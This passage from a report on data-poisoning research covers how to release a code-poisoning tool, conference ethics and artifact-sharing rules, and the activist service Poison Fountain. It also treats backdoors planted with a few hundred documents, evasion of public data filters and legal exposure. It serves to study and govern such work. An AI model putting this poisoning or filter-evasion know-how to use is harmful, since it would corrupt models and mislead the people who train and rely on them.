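The closed plan is the best of the three if the tool is hard to rebuild. If the tool is easy to rebuild, the closed plan is no better than the open one, because it saves $100,000 in expected harm but loses $100,000 in benefits. It is therefore worth timing an outsider's attempt to rebuild the tool before choosing between them. If the worst plausible harm is only $1 million, the expected harm never exceeds $1,000 and the open plan is clearly the best.

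The table leaves out some advantages of each option. Open code would attract more outside testing, so programmers would find out sooner if the protection had stopped working. The hosted plan is much easier to shut down. It can also enforce conditions like those FunPoison's developers could only recommend, for example by adding a notice to every altered file and keeping a clean copy for authorised users.

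A developer who cannot tell which case applies should start with the hosted plan, because they can publish the method or code later but cannot take it back once it is out. The delay leaves many programmers unprotected, so the developer should set a date for the next decision and say what would justify a wider release. The developer should have the plan ready before submitting the paper to a conference, because some conferences expect researchers to share their artifacts or explain why they have not.

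## Meeting and judging conference ethics requirements

Conferences usually ask a team that has built a poisoning tool to describe whom the work might harm and to provide the code. An honest description of those harms may be the team's best argument for withholding the code. Conferences change their rules on harm statements and code sharing almost every year.

### USENIX Security from 2025 to 2027

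USENIX Security, one of the four leading academic conferences on computer security, required every paper for its 2025 edition to discuss ethics. USENIX, the association that runs the conference, also published guidelines but did not require authors to follow them precisely. The guidelines encouraged authors to consider everyone their work might affect, and treated a violation of someone's rights as a bad outcome even if it caused no tangible harm.

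For 2026, USENIX also prescribed how to analyze a paper's ethics. Each paper needed an appendix of up to one page containing a stakeholder analysis or a justification for using another approach. A stakeholder is anyone whom the research or its publication could affect, including companies, the research team and society. Authors had to describe the possible harms to each stakeholder, what they had done to reduce them and which harms remained. They also had to explain separately why they had decided to do the research and why they had decided to publish it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its appendix was inadequate or had the wrong title.

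USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (July 2026) makes the ethics appendix optional for the 2027 conference, though "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every paper, and the conference can still reject one on ethical grounds. USENIX expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, which leaves more effort for those with new or substantial risks. A poisoning tool will usually pose such risks, so its authors should write the appendix anyway. They should also put the most important facts in the main text, because reviewers don't have to read optional appendices and USENIX does not make clear whether a voluntary ethics appendix counts as one.

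USENIX still recommends its 2026 guidelines as a source of examples. Their passage on dual-use research mentions anonymity systems and programs that find software flaws. Under the guidelines, researchers should think broadly about good and bad outcomes, both when they choose a project and when they publish. The passage doesn't define how much help to an attacker is too much, so authors and reviewers still have to estimate how much a paper would add to what an attacker can already do.

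Other parts of the guidelines are more definite:

- Approval from a university ethics board is not enough, because such boards are not expected to understand security research.
- Authors cannot rely on the fact that an earlier paper did something similar.
- Authors should normally report a vulnerability as soon as they find it. USENIX may reject a paper if they had not done so before submitting it and have no convincing reason.
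- It is unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then advise other researchers on how to avoid it.

The reporting rule suits some poisoning research poorly. A team that discovers a general fact about how models learn may have nobody in particular to notify. The paper should explain this so that reviewers don't mistake the missing report for an oversight.

### The pressure to share code

USENIX Security also requires every paper to have an "Open Science" appendix, which lists the artifacts that reviewers need to evaluate the work and explains how to get them. This requirement is meant to let other researchers check and reproduce results. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* for 2026, the conference would immediately reject a paper if its artifacts were not shared publicly and permanently, even if it had conditionally accepted the paper.

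That warning mentions no exceptions, but the 2026 call for papers allowed several. Authors could withhold artifacts to prevent people from using "adversarial methods" before defences were in place, as long as they explained why. USENIX required the explanation in the final paper too, so that both reviewers and readers could judge it.

Even with the exception, authors have a reason to release too much. Adding a link to the code is much easier than arguing for withholding it, especially for a doctoral student who needs the publication and knows reviewers may not accept the argument. Reviewers can reduce this pressure by treating a well-argued decision to withhold as full compliance.

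The 2027 rules improve on this in two ways. The 2026 exception seemed to depend on defences eventually arriving, which may never happen for some kinds of poisoning. The new version covers artifacts that authors cannot make public because of "adversarial risk". USENIX also now asks authors to give reviewers such artifacts in confidence, if at all possible, and to note which ones will stay private. In 2026, acceptance depended on anything the authors had provided at submission staying publicly available, so a team that showed reviewers its poisoning code could have been obliged to publish it.

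To keep reviewers anonymous, USENIX forbids tracking on the links a team uses to share its poisoned data confidentially. The team therefore cannot identify visitors to tell whether an outsider has found the data. If the conference agrees, the team can protect the files with a password that it gives only to reviewers. It should also remove the link from any version of the paper it posts online during the review.

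ACM CCS, another of the four leading conferences, had a similar rule in 2026. It encouraged authors who could not share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts that would still let reviewers assess the method. The developers of a code poison could, for instance, supply their scoring scripts and a version of the tool that inserts a harmless comment in place of the poison. Reviewers could then check how the tool selects and alters files, but they could not fully verify its effect on a model.

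### Other security and AI conferences

ACM CCS 2026 required an ethics section only from papers that raised ethical concerns, and referred authors to the USENIX 2026 policy for detailed guidance. In its *Call for Papers* for 2027, AsiaCCS similarly asks for an ethics appendix if a submission may raise concerns, and for an Open Science appendix with every submission.

The other two leading security conferences, IEEE S&P and NDSS, rely more on committees. According to Hantke and colleagues, both had a research ethics committee in early 2026, as did USENIX Security, while CCS left ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks. When a reviewer flags a worrying paper, one or two committee members examine it and question the authors. The committee can only recommend a decision, which the conference chairs make.

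The main AI conferences have developed their own forms. The table describes their 2025 rules, and authors should check the current call before relying on them.

| Conference | What authors had to write about ethics | What applied to misuse or withheld artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Nothing, but an appendix is strongly encouraged | Authors may withhold artifacts for "adversarial risk", with an explanation |
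| ACM CCS 2026 | A section, if the paper raised concerns | Authors could withhold adversarial methods that were risky to release early |
| IEEE S&P, early 2026 | No section required of every paper | An ethics committee examined flagged papers |
| NDSS, early 2026 | No section required of every paper | An ethics committee examined flagged papers |
| NeurIPS 2025 | A checklist, with reasons for the answers | Questions about harmful uses, and about safeguards for releasing risky data or models |
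| ICML 2025 | A statement of the work's broader impact | Authors had to judge whether misuse was worth discussing |
| ICLR 2025 | An optional ethics statement | A code of ethics applied to all submissions |
| ACL 2025 | A checklist on responsible research | A question about whether the paper discussed potential risks |

NeurIPS asked the most specific question about release, but only for data and models with a high risk of misuse. A program that poisons other people's files is neither data nor a model, so researchers submitting one could have answered that the question did not apply. They should have answered as though it covered code. ICML offered a ready-made sentence for papers whose consequences needed no special discussion. Using it is reasonable for a paper on a slightly faster training method, but would be a poor choice for a paper on sabotaging training.

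### What ethics sections achieve

Hantke and colleagues wanted to find out what conferences are trying to achieve with these rules. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and 37 of their review forms, and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. The interviewees described four kinds of goal:

- preventing harm to the outside world
- making the research community more aware of ethics and giving it shared norms
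- guiding individual authors and reviewers
- protecting the field's reputation

A rule can serve one of these goals and do little for another. When USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory in 2025, it rejected over 20% of the first round of submissions, mainly because they lacked the section. (This presumably counts only early rejections, since leading conferences eventually reject most submissions.) Authors certainly noticed the rule after that. But a missing section isn't evidence that the research was dangerous, so these rejections probably prevented little harm.

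More than half of the interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. Others worried that strict enforcement would encourage box-ticking, much as complicated password rules led people to reuse passwords. Two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A former conference chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement.

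Hantke and colleagues nevertheless recommend mandatory sections, with clearly defined exceptions. Team member Ben Stock co-chaired USENIX Security 2026, which had such a rule, so the team had some stake in the question. Their best argument comes from an interviewee who said that the papers with the worst problems are those whose authors don't realise ethics applies to them. An optional appendix will not help with those papers. People who build a poison usually know that it could do harm, but a team that finds a better way to clean images may not realise that it has also defeated the cloaks that artists rely on.

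Ethics committees can miss the same papers, because they normally see only what reviewers flag, and reviewers may be focused on the technical work. Hantke and colleagues suggest that committees also check a random sample. For training-sabotage research, a conference could also send the committee every paper whose authors withhold an artifact because of adversarial risk. There would be few such papers, and their authors would already have identified themselves.

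Authors publish little of their reasoning about ethics. Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading conferences in 2024, before any of the four made an ethics discussion mandatory. They found no discussion of ethics in 839. While 257 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, only 159 discussed the balance of risks and benefits or how to reduce the risks. Many of the papers without any discussion were theoretical or proposed better designs, so some of these omissions may be harmless. But a better design can still be dual-use, and the count doesn't show how many were.

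The same team interviewed 24 security researchers, who had thought about ethics much more than the papers suggest. Most had no formal training and relied on instinct, experience, or what they had learned from supervisors and colleagues. Several had dropped projects because they couldn't find an ethical way to do them, and the literature doesn't record those decisions. The interviewees had agreed to talk about ethics, so they may be more conscientious than most.

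Reviewers have to judge research through a short text that may be much better or worse than the thinking behind it. One interviewee doubted that reviewers can tell whether research was done ethically, saying, "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up." It is therefore important to ask for evidence that is hard to invent after the work is finished, such as a dated warning to a dataset maintainer or the result of an attempt to rebuild the tool.

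### Judging by consequences and judging by rights

Reviewers who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether research was ethical. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, trace many such disagreements to two traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and usually favour the action with the greatest benefit after subtracting harm. Deontologists judge an action by people's duties and rights. In the Kantian version that Kohno and colleagues use, nobody may treat another person merely as a means to an end, however good the end.

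In one of their imaginary cases, a medical implant has a security flaw. The manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody can repair the flaw, and by assumption nobody will ever exploit it. If researchers reveal it, some frightened patients will have the implant removed and lose years of life. A consequentialist would therefore keep the flaw secret, while a deontologist would reveal it because patients have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies.

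The two approaches can also conflict over a poisoning tool. Suppose a team can build its code poison in two strengths. The strong version leaves a model worse at programming than it was before it trained on the poisoned code. The weak version only removes the benefit of that training. With invented figures, the comparison might be:

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for programmers | $500,000 | $300,000 |
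| Harm to people who use the resulting models | $100,000 | $0 |
| Net benefit | $400,000 | $300,000 |

A consequentialist would choose the strong version because it does $100,000 more good overall. A deontologist could object that the models' users did not take anyone's code and never agreed to bear the cost. The strong version works better partly because these users' complaints put pressure on the developer, so the team would be using them as a means. The weak version avoids this objection.

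The two positions can also be reversed. A team that publishes its full source code does not itself attack anyone, so a deontologist who considers only the team's own actions might permit it. A consequentialist would count the attacks that others are likely to carry out with the code, and might therefore oppose release. The contrast is weaker here because a deontologist can also consider foreseeable violations. Kohno and colleagues do so when they consider what would follow if revealing the implant's flaw led to more attacks on patients.

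They recommend analysing each decision using both approaches, without settling permanently on one, and, if the answers differ, explaining which prevailed and why. Researchers should list the stakeholders and what each has at stake, then work out the benefits, harms and effects on rights of every option. They should do this twice, first assuming that no attacker appears and then assuming that one does. For a poisoning tool, the analysis without an attacker is easy to neglect, but it covers poisoned files that spread by accident.

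Kohno and colleagues also warn against choosing a decision first and then finding a theory to support it. A team has probably done this if it defends its tool by appealing to programmers' rights, then dismisses the rights of model users because the total harm is small.

They advise reviewers to explain why they think something is wrong as well as what is wrong. If one reviewer thinks a tool would do too much damage and another thinks it violates users' rights, better evidence about the amount of damage may satisfy only the first. The chairs need to know each reviewer's reason before they ask the authors for another experiment.

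### An ethics section for a code-poisoning tool

Consider again the imaginary program that lets programmers poison their own code. A weak ethics section for it might read:

> This tool is purely defensive. It protects programmers from companies that train on their code without permission. The experiments used public code and involved no human subjects, so the team did not need ethics board approval. Data poisoning is already well known, so publication gives attackers nothing new. The team will release all its code in support of open science.

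Even if most of this is true, a reviewer would learn almost nothing from it. "Purely defensive" describes the team's intention but not the tool's effects. The section mentions only the programmers and the companies, although the people who use the companies' models may suffer most. The sentence about the ethics board deals with a different kind of risk. Poisoning in general is well known, but the paper presumably claims that this poison does something earlier ones could not, and an attacker would gain that improvement. The section also treats the sharing rule as settling whether to release the code, but the rule has an exception for dangerous artifacts.

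*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of stakeholders that would have helped. It includes software maintainers, end users, vulnerable groups, the research team, other researchers and adversaries. The guide divides stakeholders into direct and indirect, but its examples place adversaries sometimes in one group and sometimes in the other, so reviewers needn't worry about the label. Two of the examples, about different papers, describe the risk from attackers in identical words, which shows how easily such analyses become routine.

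An adequate section would be specific to the tool. The details here are invented:

| Stakeholder | Possible harm | What the team did | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who use the tool | They rely on protection that has stopped working | Built in a warning that appears when a known attack defeats the tool | Copies that companies already have stay as they are |
| People who reuse the code | They pass on poisoned code without knowing | Added a notice to every file and advised against use in shared projects | Someone may copy a function without its notice |
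| Developers with permission to train | They train on poisoned code by mistake | Provided a way to request clean copies | Some delay and extra work |
| Users of models trained on the code | They get worse programs and don't know why | Chose the weakest dose that removed the benefit of training | Models that the team did not test may suffer more |
| Maintainers of public data filters | They have to deal with a new weakness | Sent them the details and a suggested fix 60 days before submission | One of the two maintainers has not replied |
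| Possible victims of a backdoor | Attackers use the method to get their own code past filters | Withheld the source code from the public | A skilled group could rebuild it |
| The research team | Legal threats, or pressure on junior members to take part | Took legal advice and let everyone decline without giving a reason | Some legal uncertainty |

The section would then explain the decisions:

> The team ran every experiment offline, so the research put no outsider at risk, but publication does carry a risk. The best earlier method got 60% of altered files past the same public filters, and this one gets 80% past. The tool supplies no trigger, but the higher rate could help someone who already has one. A programmer outside the team spent three weeks trying to rebuild the tool from the draft paper and failed. The team will therefore publish the method and a free program, but will share the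 source code only with reviewers and approved testers. It will reconsider this in six months. The team rejected a stronger dose, which would have deterred more companies, because people who use the models never agreed to bear the harm.

This version is better because the team makes claims that someone can check. They compare the tool with a specific earlier method, admit that the new one would help an attacker, and describe a decision that the analysis changed. They also admit failures, such as not having received a reply from the maintainer. A reviewer might still disagree with the decision, but would know which claims to dispute.

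### What a reviewer should ask

For the imaginary tool, these questions would be more useful than a general request to "expand the ethics discussion":

- Does the ethics section describe the same tool as the rest of the paper? USENIX asks authors of machine-learning papers to show how general and practical an attack is. That gives authors a reason to call it powerful in the introduction and harmless in the appendix.
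- Who has most reason to object to the tool, and does the section give that person's objection fairly?
- What did the team change because of the analysis? If the answer is nothing, the team may have written it after making all the decisions.
- Does the 20-point improvement over the earlier method come from something an attacker could use separately from the rest of the tool?
- Who will decide on requests for the source code, and what will they check?
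- What would make the team stop distributing the program?

Reviewers can also ask for too much. Davis and colleagues warn that ethics rules could discourage research on attacks while real attackers carry on. They want reviewers to weigh realistic harms to real people rather than "overblown hypothetical ones". A reviewer who believes that a code poison could lead to a catastrophe should therefore explain how, including which missing parts of a backdoor the tool would supply, so that the authors can answer.

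A conference's response to a problem should depend on whether the harm comes from the experiment or from publication. If a team has already posted a live poison, a better appendix cannot undo it. Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about such papers. Some wanted to reject them to avoid setting a precedent, while others thought publication would let people learn from the mistake. A few conferences have published a controversial paper with a statement of concern on its first page. But an interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that readers often find the preprint, which has no such statement.

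If the danger lies in the release, the conference can still reduce it by accepting the paper on condition that the authors remove a working program, warn a maintainer or wait for a fix. Rejection may achieve less, because the authors can post the paper online or submit it elsewhere, perhaps with all the code. One researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. A conference that accepts with conditions should put them in writing and name someone to check them. USENIX provides for checking that shared artifacts are still available when the final paper appears, but not that withheld ones have stayed private.

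### Whether conferences should judge conduct as well as papers

These rules all concern how researchers carried out and published a particular piece of work. A 2024 dispute over a NeurIPS award raised the question of whether a conference should also consider what an author may have done elsewhere.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said that its commercial products were unaffected and that online reports of the damage were greatly exaggerated. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The dismissal and lawsuit are established facts, but the sabotage is an accusation that neither of them proves.

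That December, NeurIPS gave a best paper award to a paper on image generation that the former intern had co-written. Critics called on the conference to withdraw the award. NeurIPS said in its announcement that the award committees had considered only scientific merit, not authorship, in keeping with its practice of blind review.

Blind review is a good reason for reviewers to ignore an author's reputation. It is a weaker reason when a conference gives an award, because the authors' names are public by then. An award also honours people, whereas publication mainly makes their results available. A conference could therefore reasonably publish a paper but delay an award to one of its authors.

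Deciding what evidence to require is the harder problem. If a conference withheld awards because of an accusation alone, any employer in a dispute with a former employee could block an award to that person and their co-authors. If it always ignored misconduct outside the paper, it might honour someone a court had found responsible for sabotaging colleagues' research.

It also matters whether the misconduct is connected to the paper. If an inquiry found that someone had sabotaged other people's training runs to free computers for their own experiments, the sabotage would be part of how they produced their results. A conference could then judge it much as IEEE S&P judged the Minnesota researchers' experiment on Linux maintainers. Misconduct unrelated to the paper is mainly a matter for employers and courts.

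For 2026, USENIX extended its ethics requirements slightly beyond the research itself by making authors attest that their plans after publication were ethical. A team that presented a code poison as a laboratory study while preparing to offer it as a public service would have had to defend the service too. Conferences could adopt a similarly clear rule for awards, stating which findings by a court or formal inquiry would count and how the accused author could reply. They should do so before the next case, so that nobody writes the rule with a particular person in mind.

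## Responding to use, misuse and spread after release

Other people may use a published finding for a purpose the researchers never considered. About three months after the 250-document paper on backdoors came out, activists reportedly encouraged by it were running a public service to damage AI models in general.

### Poison Fountain

Zhang and colleagues date the release of the service, Poison Fountain, to December 2025, while Landymore's article for Futurism dates it to early January 2026. The Register reported on it that January, with help from an anonymous member. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), which follows The Register's account, reports that five people are involved and that some of them work for major American AI companies. The claim about their employers comes from the anonymous member.

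On the project's website, the members say they want to damage machine intelligence because they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that it threatens the human species. The anonymous member told The Register that nobody could stop a technology already available worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons."

Nightshade's creators defend their tool as a deterrent to unlicensed training. Poison Fountain's members can't defend their service that way because they object to the models themselves, and would presumably still want to damage the models of a developer that had licensed all its data.

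Website owners take part by forwarding crawlers' requests to the project's feed, which generates new faulty text or code for each one. The developer has published settings for common web servers and runs a second copy of the feed on Tor, an anonymity network. In February the developer opened a Reddit community for the project, and by June had announced 11 new versions of the generator.

Each version took effect on every cooperating website without any action by their owners. The operators could replace general errors with a backdoor in the same way, though Zhang and colleagues don't report such a switch.

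### How a result about backdoors became an argument for general damage

According to Red Hot Cyber, the idea for Poison Fountain came largely from Anthropic's October research, which the article says showed that even a few malicious documents can significantly affect a model's behaviour. The article doesn't mention that the attack in that research relied on a trigger. Poison Fountain's errors have no common trigger, and general damage seems to depend on the share of bad text, as Halder and colleagues found. Anthropic's 250-document result therefore gives little reason to expect a few hundred faulty pages to make a model worse at programming.

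People other than activists have also exaggerated the result. The civil-disobedience essay in Stuff, which has a data science lecturer among its three authors, states that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of models "of any size", but the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights. Anthropic had explained that it tested only simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, but it had also written that the number of documents was nearly constant "regardless of model and training data size". Readers seem to have forgotten that the 250-document figure came from tests of simple backdoors.

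UK AISI said it released the research to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models. The research also reached people who wanted to attack models, but this is weak evidence that publishing it was a mistake. The account of what inspired Poison Fountain is second-hand, and Nightshade had made poisoning famous two years earlier. Poison Fountain's members also already had a motive, and they don't appear to have taken a method from the paper.

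They seem to have gained confidence that a few people could hurt a large company's model. A researcher who estimates marginal uplift should count such encouragement as well as the time and skill a paper saves, even if the encouragement rests on a misreading.

Researchers can make misreadings less likely with little effort by putting the main limit in the sentence that journalists are likely to quote. "About 250 documents can plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights" is less striking than "250 documents can poison any model", but it is also less useful as a call to action. If people misread the result anyway, the researchers should correct them publicly. They can do this without helping a poisoning service improve its attacks, for example by explaining that the experiment did not measure general damage.

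### How far data poisoning has spread

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study by Zhang and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how widely people have taken up these tools. The researchers collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, covering November 2022 to June 2026. Four of the communities discuss AI in general, and the other 21 exist to support, oppose or debate it. The researchers searched the posts for known tools and actions and found 23,913 matches. A language model classified 3,312 of these as describing a concrete action against AI.

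Only 151 of those actions, or 4.6%, involved data poisoning, but that share is a rough guide. The researchers counted posts that proposed, announced, asked about or seriously discussed an action, so the figure is not a count of attacks. They also classed most posts about Nightshade as image cloaking, because the tool works by altering pictures. Their search found nearly every post about a cloak or a tarpit but missed most actions that involved no named tool, such as asking a company to leave one's work out of training.

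Poison Fountain's developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author in the project's own community, and 22.9% of the comments. In 39.5% of the threads, posts or comments claimed that the poison works, and in 16.3% they expressed doubt. The audience for poisoning may be much larger. AdNews reports that another Reddit group, r/poison, started in January and had 46,000 followers by August 2026, though following a group takes little effort. Someone who wants Poison Fountain to add a safeguard should probably start with its developer rather than the forum's readers.

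Its output has reached a public archive, but not in large amounts. Zhang and colleagues looked for pages from eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them:

| Source | Distinct documents in Common Crawl |
|---|---|
| Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit | 495 |
| A blogger's self-built tarpit | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 |

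The tools' developers run all three addresses, so these figures don't show how much poison arrives through cooperating websites. Common Crawl had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain website that the researchers checked. Fourteen documents would be far too few for a backdoor like the one in Anthropic's experiment, which failed even with 100. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected many more, but the companies don't publish what they store.

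If Poison Fountain's output reaches a developer, public filters may not stop it, since a public curation pipeline passed the tool's code almost as often as real code. But that pipeline takes code from public repositories, not web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the poisoned code to a repository. Another tool, Slopinator, already automates this step.

The researchers also searched FineWeb, a published pretraining corpus, for the tools' output. They found one page, from Nepenthes, in more than 443 million documents. Poison Fountain is too recent to appear there, because FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025. None of this shows that any of the tools has damaged a trained model.

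### A small change that helps tarpits

Zhang and colleagues also faced a dual-use decision. The blogger's self-built tarpit had survived public filters far better than the well-known ones, so the researchers rebuilt its page format to find out why. In one pipeline, a small change to the format raised the survival rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. They describe the change in their paper's abstract, where anyone who runs a tarpit can easily find it.

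The study's ethics statement argues that the work introduces no new attack, releases no poison that someone could deploy, and describes a general limitation of published filters. This defence covers the pages and the code, but the change is simple enough to describe in a sentence and make without either, so withholding the code would provide little protection.

There is still a reasonable case for publishing it. The filters' rules are public, so a patient operator could have found the change on their own. Tarpit pages are mostly nonsense, so they don't teach a model any particular falsehood. A third pipeline, using a trained classifier, rejected all the pages with or without the change. People who maintain the weaker pipelines also need to know exactly what went wrong.

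But most tarpit operators probably aren't that patient, and someone with more harmful text might benefit from the same change. The researchers could have told the pipelines' maintainers first and published only the two percentages and the general conclusion that page format matters. They could have added the details after a fix or within 30 to 90 days. Their ethics statement mentions no such warning. They would have lost very little by waiting, since their conclusion about the filters doesn't depend on readers being able to copy the change.

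### Duties after release

Once copies exist, only some responses still work, and which ones depends on whether the problem is a running service, a program on other people's computers, or material that crawlers have already collected.

| Duty | Running service | Downloaded program | Material already collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Take effect for everyone | Help users who install them | No effect |
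| Warnings | Can reach every participating website | Reach users who check for notices or follow the news | Help developers decide what to search for |
| A contact for affected people | Works | Works | Works, and may be how the maker first learns of harm |
| Signatures for filtering | The operator can add one to all new output | Only new versions will add one | Work only if the material carried one from the start |
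| Withdrawal | Ends the supply | Stops new downloads from the maker | No effect |

A signature is a feature that lets developers recognise a tool's output and leave it out of a corpus. The simplest kind is a list of known files, but this would be almost useless against Poison Fountain, because 98% of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected from it were unique. Detecting the errors themselves is also difficult. The researchers asked six language models to identify defective documents and measured their agreement with human annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92.

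A fixed mark on every page would be much easier to find. A list of the addresses that serve the poison would also help, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI developers watch for addresses that users disclose. The list would miss websites that quietly forward requests, unless their owners added them. Owners who only want to stay out of training data have little reason to object to being identified, because developers would then filter out their pages as they asked, but someone running a service to make models fail has strong reason to refuse.

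The maker also can't control what other people build. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is an add-on for the forum software Discourse, from a developer with no connection to the project. It puts hidden links to poisoned pages on a forum, but by default it uses robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away from those pages. The developer warns forum owners that they are trusting and passing on whatever the service generates.

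The forum add-on has a robots.txt rule, which makes it more careful than Poison Fountain itself. Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's feed returns generated material for every address, including robots.txt, so a crawler that requests the rules there receives that material instead. But a forum owner can switch off the add-on's rule, and someone else could publish a version without it. Safeguards work better in the service itself because they then apply to everyone who relies on it.

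Shutting down a service needs some planning. Forums that use the add-on keep each poisoned page for at most 24 hours before fetching new material, so a change at the feed should reach them in about that time. But Red Hot Cyber reports that the project encourages visitors to store and distribute the poison, and the operators can't recall those copies.

An abandoned service may be worse than a working one. If the operators let its web address expire, websites may keep forwarding crawlers to it, and whoever buys the address can decide what the crawlers receive. Carlini and colleagues exposed the same weakness in image datasets that rely on expired domains. The operators should therefore keep paying for the address, answer every request with an error message, and ask the websites to remove the settings that forward crawlers there.

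Taking down a false page can still help when chatbots find it by searching the web. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the story, presumably because they had found the page through search. If so, removing such a page should stop most of the false answers once it drops out of search results. The maker of a tool that has put falsehoods on live pages should deal with those pages before archives.

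The paper, the program and any notice on altered files should give a contact address, and more than one person should read and answer the messages, because researchers change jobs. A dataset maintainer who finds poisoned files will need to know which version of the tool made them and how to recognise the rest, so the tool's developers should keep records of both, even after withdrawing the tool.

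Someone who has published only a finding has no service to shut down, but they can correct misreadings, answer questions from affected developers and help with a filter. They should do more if their work clearly contributed to an attack, but even then they aren't responsible for running someone else's service.

### Legal exposure in the United States

No court appears to have decided whether poisoning training data breaks a computer-misuse law. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing or intentionally damaging computers without authorisation. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues apply it to an experiment in which poisoned health data changed the drug doses of a tenth of patients by 359%. They think an attack like that "could plausibly" violate the Act, because prosecutors could treat the poisoned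 examples as transmitted code that damaged the model.

They are less sure about open-ended systems that learn from the public. It is hard to say when ordinary input becomes malicious, or how much worse a model must become before it counts as damaged. A chatbot trained on much of the web raises both problems. A poisoner could also argue that the crawler requested the page, so nobody entered the company's computers without permission.

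Arguing that other people's software did the damage would be a weaker defence. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had damaged university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The comparison isn't exact, because that program spread by itself, whereas a poisoned page stays where it is until a crawler collects it.

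Enforcement may also become stricter. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order doesn't change what the CFAA prohibits, but it could draw prosecutors' attention to a service that uses AI to write its poison.

Someone who poisons data cannot assume that a crawler broke the law by collecting it. *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares* (Crocker, 2022) explains that in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court found that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act likely does not bar scraping a public website against its owner's wishes. The scraper might still have infringed copyright or broken a contract, but that wouldn't automatically entitle the owner to damage the scraper's model.

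Bick (2024), a lawyer, calls poisoning a "legal self-help technique", but is describing people who protect an AI program by modifying its algorithm to produce particular errors. That is closer to a developer sabotaging its own model than to a website owner damaging someone else's.

An AI company could also sue, possibly for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), California requires proof of injury to the property itself, and economic harm is not enough. The company would have to persuade a court that a less accurate model counts as injured property even though the company's servers work as before. A breach of the company's terms of service is likely, according to Stuff's essay, but a website owner who never accepted those terms could dispute that.

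### Legal exposure in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly commit an unauthorised act with the intent to impair a program or make data less reliable, or while being reckless about those effects. It is also an offence to supply a tool believing it is likely to be used for such a crime, so the maker of a poisoning tool could face charges even if they never used it. A court would have to decide whether giving a crawler the page it requested is an unauthorised act.

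The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise serious, intentional interference with systems or data. It also covers people who distribute tools intending others to use them for these offences. National laws differ in the details, and the directive was not written with training data in mind. The EU's AI Act, as Stuff's essay notes, requires developers and organisations to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect poisoning. It does not make it a crime for artists to cloak their work.

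European copyright law offers website owners a milder option. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets them reserve their rights against automated mining of their work. In the discussion of the Discourse add-on, a user posted a standard robots.txt file from Cloudflare that expressly does this. If a developer ignores a valid reservation, the owner may have a copyright claim, which they can pursue without damaging anything.

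### Makers, operators and users

Responsibility is harder to assign when one person invents a method, another runs a service and a third forwards crawlers to it. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses a similar problem with AI agents. A US appeals court reasoned that a person, not the software, does the "accessing" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it can be hard to tell which person. The case did not concern poisoning, though a court would face much the same difficulty with a poisoning service.

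Someone who publishes only a finding probably faces the least legal risk. The operator of a service probably faces the most, because the operator chooses what each crawler receives, and a website owner who forwards requests to the service falls somewhere in between. Poison Fountain's stated wish to inflict damage would make its operators' intent much easier to prove, and a website owner who had read that statement could hardly claim to have misunderstood the service's purpose.

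A toolmaker whose purpose is protective can keep evidence of that, such as notices on altered files, clean copies for licensed users and records of why they rejected a stronger poison. An ethics section that names the likely victims could help show that the maker took care, but under a law that punishes recklessness, a prosecutor could also use it to show that the maker knew the risk.
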